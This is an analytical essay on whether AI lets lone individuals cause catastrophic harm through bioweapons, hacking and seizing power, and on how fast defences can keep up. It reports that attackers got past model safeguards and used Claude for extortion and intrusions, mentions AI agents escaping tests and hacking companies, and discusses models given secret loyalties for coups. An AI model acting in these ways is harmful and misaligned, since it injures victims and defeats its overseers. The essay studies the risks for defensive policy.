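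Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already reached it. If the specialists' estimates were right, the annual risk had already risen fivefold. They also thought that mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

In a later forecast, made before the results of the laboratory trial came out, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. About 6 percent of both groups did. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters often overestimate how much an intervention will achieve.

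Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve at exams and overestimated how much that progress would help beginners. The second mistake makes the 1.5 percent estimate look doubtful, because the specialists gave it on the assumption that an exam score would translate into practical danger. But models have improved a lot since the trial, so returning to 0.3 percent would be just as careless. The forecasts are best read as evidence that informed people consider a large rise in risk plausible. Even the higher estimate is for an event far smaller than the devastation Bostrom describes, and it includes epidemics that groups or states might cause.

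### Viruses designed with AI

Chatbots mainly give people knowledge that experts already have. Another kind of AI model, trained on genetic sequences, may help experts make things that have never existed. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

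*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues that governments still have time to build several layers of defence against biological weapons made with AI's help. It says they should do so before AI's ability to help make such weapons becomes undeniable, because by then it would be too late.

Specialists disagree about how far the results with bacterial viruses apply to human diseases. Those who are worried point out that a few years ago no AI system could design any working virus. Sceptics reply that the team copied the general plan of one very small and well-studied virus, and that most designs still failed. The researchers could also test their designs safely in bacteria, while somebody trying to design a human plague would have no comparable way to find out whether it spread between people.

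Researchers also disagree about safeguards. The Stanford and Arc team used models that their developers had trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. That should make the models less useful for designing a human disease, but anyone with an open-weight model can train it further on public sequences, and other researchers have found that this restores at least some of the missing ability.

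For now, this work raises the possible severity of an attack more than the number of people who could carry one out. A beginner who can't grow cells and assemble DNA gains little from a better design, and the laboratory trial suggests that most beginners can't. The danger would be much greater if chatbots or automated laboratories removed the need for those skills.

### Attackers who used chatbots

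People have already used chatbots before real attacks. On 1 January 2025 a serving American special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He killed only himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings.

In May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Investigators found that he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Authorities also charged another man with supplying him with chemicals, so he may not count as a lone attacker. The bomber believed it was wrong to bring people into the world. This resembles the views of the people Torres feared might press a doomsday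 button, so that type of attacker is no longer purely theoretical.

Neither case shows that AI helped much. The soldier had military training, and bombers built far deadlier devices, such as the Oklahoma City bomb, long before chatbots existed. A chatbot may have saved both men time or given them confidence, but there is no way to know how the attacks would have gone without it.

A later case shows that a developer can notice a dangerous person and still fail to prevent an attack. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about violence, but hadn't told the police because it saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. There is no good evidence that AI increased the number of deaths.

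Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to lead to more attempts and more successes, but they stress that they are judging the direction of the change, not its size. They also note that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 because people passed on practical skill, which had little to do with AI. Attackers increasingly use AI because nearly everybody does, so an attacker's use of it doesn't show that it caused the harm.

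### One person doing the work of a criminal team

The evidence is much stronger in computer crime, where AI can carry out the work as well as explain it. In 2025 a hacker used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the victims. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports at least 17 targets, including health care, emergency services and government organisations. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic concluded that one user could now operate like an entire criminal team.

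Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another lone operator in more detail. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and companies that serve them, and got into at least 14. The activist used stolen access keys, so the AI use was charged to other people's accounts. AI agents searched for weaknesses and reviewed code, and Claude helped develop a previously undocumented method of breaking into websites.

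The activist took about 140,000 records from one victim, including people's political opinions. The activist then built and published a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks, so that visitors could look up people linked to a political movement. This seriously harmed a large number of people, though nobody died.

Most of the other cases in Anthropic's report involve organisations, so they are weaker evidence about individual reach. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but its one known test launch appears to have failed. The people in these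 groups already had hardware, colleagues or specialist knowledge.

Lone operators can still learn methods from organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI agents did much of the hacking. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method used by every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Anyone can now download software that coordinates such agents.

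The activist did far more than most lone hackers could have done without AI, but skilled individuals had already done as much. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer, working alone, took data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One and broke into the files of more than 30 other organisations. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 reached far more computers than either of them did. AI has probably increased the number of people who can do what only a very good hacker could do before, but these cases don't show that it has raised the limit on what one person can do.

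Anthropic similarly concludes that AI made hacking cheaper and faster, so attackers could pursue more victims, including some who would once not have been worth the trouble. The possible gain from each victim stayed about the same. None of the hacking operations relied on an entirely new kind of attack. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

The distinction between scale and convenience may not matter much to victims. If ten times as many people can each rob 40 organisations, total harm could rise tenfold even though no individual can do more than before. Making attacks easier is even more dangerous when one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with a contagious pathogen.

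The report describes no lone attacker trying to make such a pathogen. Its five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One scientist spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. In another case, a company that resold access to Claude began using a rival's more permissive model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the company's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

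The company chose these cases because they were notable, and it estimates uplift from what it can see, without a comparison group. It also benefits from looking vigilant. A larger gap is that people who run downloaded models leave no record with any developer. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, nobody in the report used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the activist who broke into 14 organisations did it without the best AI available.

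## Fast or gradual spread: whether defences have time

The argument's last premise is that defences will not be ready in time. People who debate it often confuse how fast the best AI models improve with how fast the same abilities reach everyone and how fast defenders prepare. The best models could improve quickly without helping lone attackers if the new abilities stayed on guarded servers. Slow improvement could still be dangerous if anyone could download each improved model the next day and defenders needed ten years to respond.

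### How fast the best models improve

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures improvement by *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly programming, and then has a model attempt the same ones. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

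A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons differ greatly between fields and that models do worse on messy tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about real work at their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An attack would also be messy work, so a model could probably do less for an attacker than the benchmark suggests.

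The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

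### How fast everyone else catches up

A lone attacker gains most when an open-weight model is as capable as a hosted one, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on local hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind publicly available hosted models by looking up when a hosted model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened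 slightly since the previous October.

Open models appear further behind the frontier on tests that are less public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. FutureSearch reports that CAISI, the US government's evaluator, also put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Developers can tune a model to questions that are already on the internet, even by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to how it handles unfamiliar problems. In computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

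The estimates therefore range from about three to ten months, and none of them measures capability in biology. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

No comparable index exists for defences, and their speeds vary widely. A browser maker can repair a flaw in days, while the first COVID-19 vaccines, in 2020, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. Even when a defence exists, people may not be using it. Microsoft issued a repair for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but many owners still hadn't installed it two months later, so the WannaCry worm was able to use the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

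### The exposure window

A simple model combines the speed of spread with the speed of defence. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in one developer's hosted model. Open copies arrive *L* months later, and an adequate defence is in place *D* months after the capability first appeared. The exposure window is

*W* = *D* − *L*, or zero if the defence is ready first.

With a lag of eight months and a defence that takes three years, *W* is 28 months. Multiplying *W* by the rate of successful attacks gives the expected number of successes in that time. If attackers make three serious attempts a year and 2 percent succeed (again, made-up numbers), that is 0.06 successes a year, or 0.14 over 28 months. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13 percent. The table keeps the same attack rate and changes the timing.

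| Case | Lag (months) | Defence (months) | Exposure window (months) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 36 | 28 | 13% |
| Open copies arrive after 3 months | 3 | 36 | 33 | 15% |
| Open copies take twice as long | 16 | 36 | 20 | 10% |
| Defenders start a year early | 8 | 24 | 16 | 8% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 8 | 18 | 10 | 5% |
| Defence ready first | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

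Delaying the spread by a month shortens the window as much as finishing the defence a month sooner. But when the defence takes much longer than the spread, there is more time to cut from the defence. In the starting case, doubling the lag before the spread shortens the window by 29 percent, while halving the defence time shortens it by 64 percent. A good forecast also helps, because defenders who see a capability coming can start work before it exists.

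The formula doesn't include the speed of improvement, but that speed affects how far the best hosted models advance during the window. Eight months at METR's pace is about 2.2 doublings, so by the time anyone can download the capability, the best hosted models can handle tasks 4.7 times as long. Defenders with access to those models would have a real advantage over attackers. Its size depends on the tasks, because the same multiple in task length can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

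Fast improvement also creates new threats before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If the trend lasted, horizons would double ten times in three years, making them about 1,000 times as long. If a new dangerous capability appeared every year and each had a window of 28 months, two or three windows would be open at any time. Defenders would then have to divide their money and staff among several problems, which would probably lengthen every window.

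The model leaves out a good deal. Thieves, insiders and people who get around a hosted AI model's safeguards can attack before any open copy exists. Other attackers will need months to learn to use what they download, and some will never manage it. Defences also arrive piece by piece, so the risk usually falls gradually instead of ending on a particular day, and for some threats an adequate defence may never arrive.

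### The case that gradual spread protects people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing a method, turning it into useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at that speed, institutions will have time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, such as better computer security, over attempts to keep AI away from people. Another essay from their publisher, the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that controls modelled on nuclear treaties would be enormously costly and harder to enforce than those treaties.

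The history of slow adoption is persuasive for companies, but it doesn't fit lone attackers well. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a compliance department, while the hospital has to buy new software, test it and train its staff. Slow adoption could therefore hold back defenders more than attackers.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes controls on the best models at any given time from controls on a fixed level of ability. She argues that governments might manage the first, but that preventing an ability from spreading would take ever more intrusive controls as it gets cheaper to reproduce. She calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers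 will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer and better forecasts to start it earlier. Some of the preparations would use AI, but others are ordinary measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack and training the companies that run power and water systems.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) similarly proposes adaptation as a complement to limits on AI's capabilities. It divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might mean deterring the attacker, securing the controls and restoring the electricity quickly. Each reduces the total harm, so a society that recovers well can tolerate some successful attacks, though this works much less well for irreversible harm.

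OpenAI has long used a related argument for what it calls iterative deployment. It says that releasing gradually stronger models lets people learn what AI can do and governments make rules while mistakes are still small. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months because it worried about misuse. Now it also gives some users access before others. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

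Iterative deployment produces information that secret development can't. No laboratory would have discovered in advance all the ways people misuse chatbots. But a company that sells AI has an interest in believing that releasing it makes the world safer. Each release also gives competitors something to study and imitate, which may shorten the time they take to catch up.

### Why people may waste the time

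Time to prepare helps only if people use it, and societies usually wait for visible harm before they act. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after September 2001, and South Korea replaced its subway interiors after the Daegu fire. Those societies could learn from the disasters because nearly all of their people were still alive. A first attack that killed hundreds of millions would leave much less opportunity to prepare for a second.

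Gradual spread may help by producing smaller attacks first. If capable attackers appear a few at a time and most fail, their failures could frighten governments into acting. This is most plausible when small and large attacks use similar methods, as they often do in computer crime, and less plausible for a contagious pathogen, because an outbreak might either die out or spread around the world, with few outcomes in between. Police might also mistake a failed attempt for a natural illness or an odd local crime, as Japanese officials did when they left samples from Aum Shinrikyo's building untested.

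A quiet period can also mislead good observers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who develops open models, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that little seemed to have changed more than a month after a powerful open-weight hacking model came out. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which people called "Black October". He largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but is nervous about it. A month is a short time for criminals to build an operation around a new tool, so the early calm was weak evidence either way.

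People do sometimes prepare before a disaster. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies were hopeful about what defenders could do in that time, and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their claim that AI already offers new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. But the letter was partly a reaction to visible harm, since AI agents had already escaped from tests and hacked other companies in several incidents.

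Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. If several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She argues that using the buffer well is a better strategy than trying to block access for ever.

### The offence-defence balance

How long a defence takes depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if neither outspends the other. In some contests, more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

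Software flaws provide a good example. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which on average number

1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers have 90 usable flaws. If each finds half, attackers have 250. The number falls back to 90 when each side finds 90 percent, and to zero when each finds them all. If AI keeps getting better at finding flaws, defenders should eventually win, but only after a dangerous period.

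That result assumes every repair reaches users before attackers strike. If only 60 percent do, the formula becomes 1,000 × *p* × (1 − 0.6*p*), which gives a very different outcome.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every repair arrives in time | Usable flaws if 60% of repairs arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 94 |
| 50% | 250 | 350 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 |
| 100% | 0 | 400 |

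If repairs are slow, better AI leaves attackers with about four times as many usable flaws as they had at the start. How much defenders gain from AI therefore depends heavily on routine maintenance, such as whether a hospital restarts its computers to install an update. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, though AI could check it before anyone uses it.

### What restricted access to Claude Mythos bought

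In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated hacking attacks from beginning to end on its own. It gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing but didn't release the model to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

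Restricted access gave defenders a head start of only roughly five months. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also limited it to trusted partners at first, but soon anyone could download it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

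Five months was enough to find thousands of flaws but not to protect everyone from them, partly because a fix can itself help attackers. When the developers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can study it to work out what was wrong, and users are exposed until they receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. Using about $1,000 worth of computing, the model built an attack that worked against six recent releases and could read files on a person's computer once they visited a web page.

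An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page and then do something harmful with the files. But a skilled person once had to do this kind of analysis by hand, and as it gets easier, defenders must deliver repairs faster. Finding flaws sooner doesn't shorten the model's *D* much if delivering repairs is the slow part.

Secrecy among defenders can also fail. In October several groups used a hosted OpenAI model to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. They planned to distribute the repair before announcing the problem, but *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the news came out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who knew of the problem early, apologised for the stress he caused by sending out repaired versions ahead of schedule.

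Lambert had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more break-ins but no collapse. Events so far fit that forecast fairly well, since Black October strained security teams and coincided with some large thefts but didn't bring down power or water systems. The restriction may still have helped, because if the same model had reached everyone in April, criminals would presumably have had access to some of the 10,000 flaws, and nobody can say what they would have done with them.

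The defenders' response was also encouraging. Many of October's alarming announcements came from people who found flaws in order to fix them, so a sharp rise in reported flaws partly reflects defensive work. However, a five-month wait would do little to hinder a lone attacker.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In computer security, defenders have also tried to gain time by withholding a discovery. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve. The weaknesses are in that mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code can't remove them, and users have to switch to different methods.

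Those methods already exist. The US standards agency NIST began looking for them in 2016 because future quantum computers might break the older ones, and it published its first *post-quantum* standards in 2024. The new methods use different mathematics, and the new findings don't affect them. Before December, many organisations had planned to finish switching in the 2030s. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, and their critical systems are due to switch sooner.

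The two companies told the US government first, and on 2 December the government called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The public announcement three days later named no methods and gave no exact dates of discovery. The two companies also limited access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards on their models.

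They had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers and gave criminals almost nothing. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

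In this case *L* is the time until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and it may be shorter than the companies hope. Two laboratories found them separately within months of each other, so a third could too. The announcement makes this more likely, because people search harder for something once they know it exists. Saying nothing would have kept that clue from attackers but left most organisations without a reason to hurry. The companies seem to have made a reasonable compromise by saying enough to prompt organisations to act without revealing where the weaknesses are.

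Outsiders can only estimate how much time is left. If publicly available models reach the same ability in early 2027 and open-weight models follow three to ten months later, an attacker might be able to download a model with that ability between the spring of 2027 and early 2028. The two companies should mostly be safe by then, but many banks, hospitals and makers of cars or routers probably won't be, because replacing cryptography in old equipment can take years. The estimate could easily be wrong, since finding the weaknesses may also have taken expert guidance and a lot of computing power.

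Switching may not protect old secrets, either. If the weaknesses affect methods that keep messages private, someone who has already recorded encrypted messages could read them later. Spies are more likely than lone attackers to have large collections of recorded messages.

Even so, defenders are in a much better position than they would otherwise have been, because they had spent a decade preparing for quantum computers and that preparation happened to cover this threat too.

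### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send a repair to hundreds of millions of computers overnight, and the repair can be copied as easily as an attack. An AI that finds a flaw can often write and test the correction within minutes. Biological defence takes longer, because researchers who identify a weakness in the human immune system have to design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to accept them.

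Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and AI may make that step faster. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. By late 2021, nearly two years after the outbreak began, only about half the world's people had received a dose. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines, aims to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days. But if cases doubled every three days, an outbreak would in theory grow from one person to more than eight billion in 99 days. Immunity, quarantine and fear would slow it long before then, but a vaccine designed after an attack would still arrive too late for a great many people.

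The lag may also have ended for some models. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, on Epoch AI's general index in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores higher than Claude Fable 5 did in June. That same month, Anthropic found it hard to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached the company's higher danger threshold for biology. A general score doesn't prove equal skill in virology, but a developer's biology safeguards give defenders only the time it takes an open model to catch up.

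An attacker faces some of the same delays as a vaccine maker, because both must wait for cells and viruses to grow. Those delays give defenders time to interfere before an attack, for instance when somebody orders DNA. Other defences, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses, work without anyone knowing which disease is coming, and they would also help against natural epidemics. Governments could start on them years before a dangerous capability appears. In the model, a defence that takes years to build can be ready before the open copies arrive only if work starts that early.

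## Many holders or few: the lone attacker and the lone ruler

Until better defences exist, governments and companies can gain time by limiting the most powerful AI to a few people. Fewer people could then use it for an attack, but this may lead to *concentration of power*, where one person or a small group can act and no one else can stop them. Giving everyone powerful AI makes it harder for anyone to rule the rest, but it also arms every potential attacker, including the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

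Before they had built anything, the founders of OpenAI were arguing about whether many people or only a few should have powerful AI. Much of their disagreement with their critics came from different expectations about how fast AI would improve.

### The dispute over OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed in June that the technology be used for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed AI seemed the safest. But the same email suggested that five people, including Altman and Musk, should decide how to use it whenever the right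 use wasn't obvious. In November Altman added that OpenAI's board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

When Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it. His answer assumes that AI improves slowly enough for many people to have similarly powerful AI at the same time.

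Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and they send every household the instructions, even though a small mistake in building one destroys half the world. No nation gains a monopoly, but within a week mistakes have destroyed both hemispheres. The story resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes", except that careless people do the damage instead of malicious ones.

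Alexander worried less about Dr. Evil than about "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but skips safety tests. "Dr. Good" needs years for testing, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. If Dr. Good also publishes every advance, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. This objection to OpenAI's plan depends on a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI, and on such AI being hard to control. Alexander accepted that the plan made the most sense if AI improved gradually and people could control it.

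Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. In the nearly 11 years since the essay, AI has instead improved through a series of steadily stronger models. Several companies now have models of similar strength, and open-weight models are only months behind. The speed of progress so far fits Altman's assumption better than Alexander's. That could change, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI.

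Alexander also doubted that concentrated power was so dangerous. He argued that a government would notice a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself and would act, and that the United States had mostly failed to exploit its brief nuclear monopoly. He thought even a world run by Google would be far better than extinction. He may be right, but he relies on the government to stop a company that becomes too powerful, and that is no protection if the people seizing power already run the government.

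On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk the essay, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that openness would be dangerous in a hard takeoff and that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should get the science, though sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) quoted the email during a legal dispute with Musk, but the main text of its post left out the remark about sharing everything to help recruitment.

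Sutskever's plan assumes that developers will see dangerous AI coming early enough to stop publishing, and that nobody else can finish the work from what they have already published. Both assumptions are plausible if progress is gradual but unlikely to hold in a hard takeoff.

A later post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, made a different objection. It argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but that a close competitor gave each laboratory a reason to skip safety work in case the other finished first. Musk and Altman, however, feared a laboratory with that kind of lead.

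By September 2017 two of the founders, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had the same fear about Musk, who wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company and hold most of its shares. They told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one built on AI as capable as people, and that they shouldn't create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. OpenAI published the exchange during the lawsuit, so it may have chosen material that favours its own side (OpenAI, 2024). Musk had written that his initial control would change quickly and he would end up with about a quarter of the influence on a 16-person board. The negotiations failed, and he left the following February.

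### LeCun's good AI against bad AI

LeCun made a similar case for wide access in a 2024 interview with TIME. He wanted developers to open AI up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said smarter, better-behaved AIs would take down any harmful AI, much as police forces and armies deal with dangerous people.

This depends on two assumptions about speed. The first is that AI improves gradually, so no one switches on a machine that takes over the world a minute later. That has held up well so far. The second is that defenders stay ahead. The best hosted models are months ahead of anything an attacker can download, but that lead helps only where defenders are limited by how capable their AI is. It may be enough against hackers. After the release of a contagious pathogen, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for vaccine trials and factories,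 so the offence-defence balance matters as well as who has the smarter AI.

The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if AI were openly available. LeCun replied that many Americans can already get extremely powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said it was a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. His answer rather weakens his argument, since it means well-armed good people haven't reliably stopped well-armed bad ones.

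LeCun has since left Meta but hasn't changed his mind. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of hacking and biological weapons widely overstated and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He also said that AI can improve itself only in very special fields, chiefly coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so self-improvement in those fields may be enough for one company to get far ahead of its rivals.

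LeCun's best argument for openness is one he made in Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he warned that restricting access to AI would let a small number of companies control what people read and learn. That would be a serious concentration of power even if nobody staged a coup, and the argument doesn't depend on good AI defeating bad AI.

### How AI could let one person take power

Amodei fears that AI will replace the soldiers, police and officials who can now refuse a ruler's orders. How much that matters depends on how many people a ruler needs and how likely each of them is to refuse.

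Suppose an illegal plan needs *n* people and each of them refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that they all obey is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5 percent, that chance is only 0.6 percent for a plan that needs 100 people. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 60 percent.

Refusal has sometimes been enough of a safeguard, but it is unreliable because real refusals aren't independent and a ruler can often replace those who refuse. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army removed him and used the troops anyway. In August 1991 Soviet special forces held back from storming the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within three days.

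*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the government and army later use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

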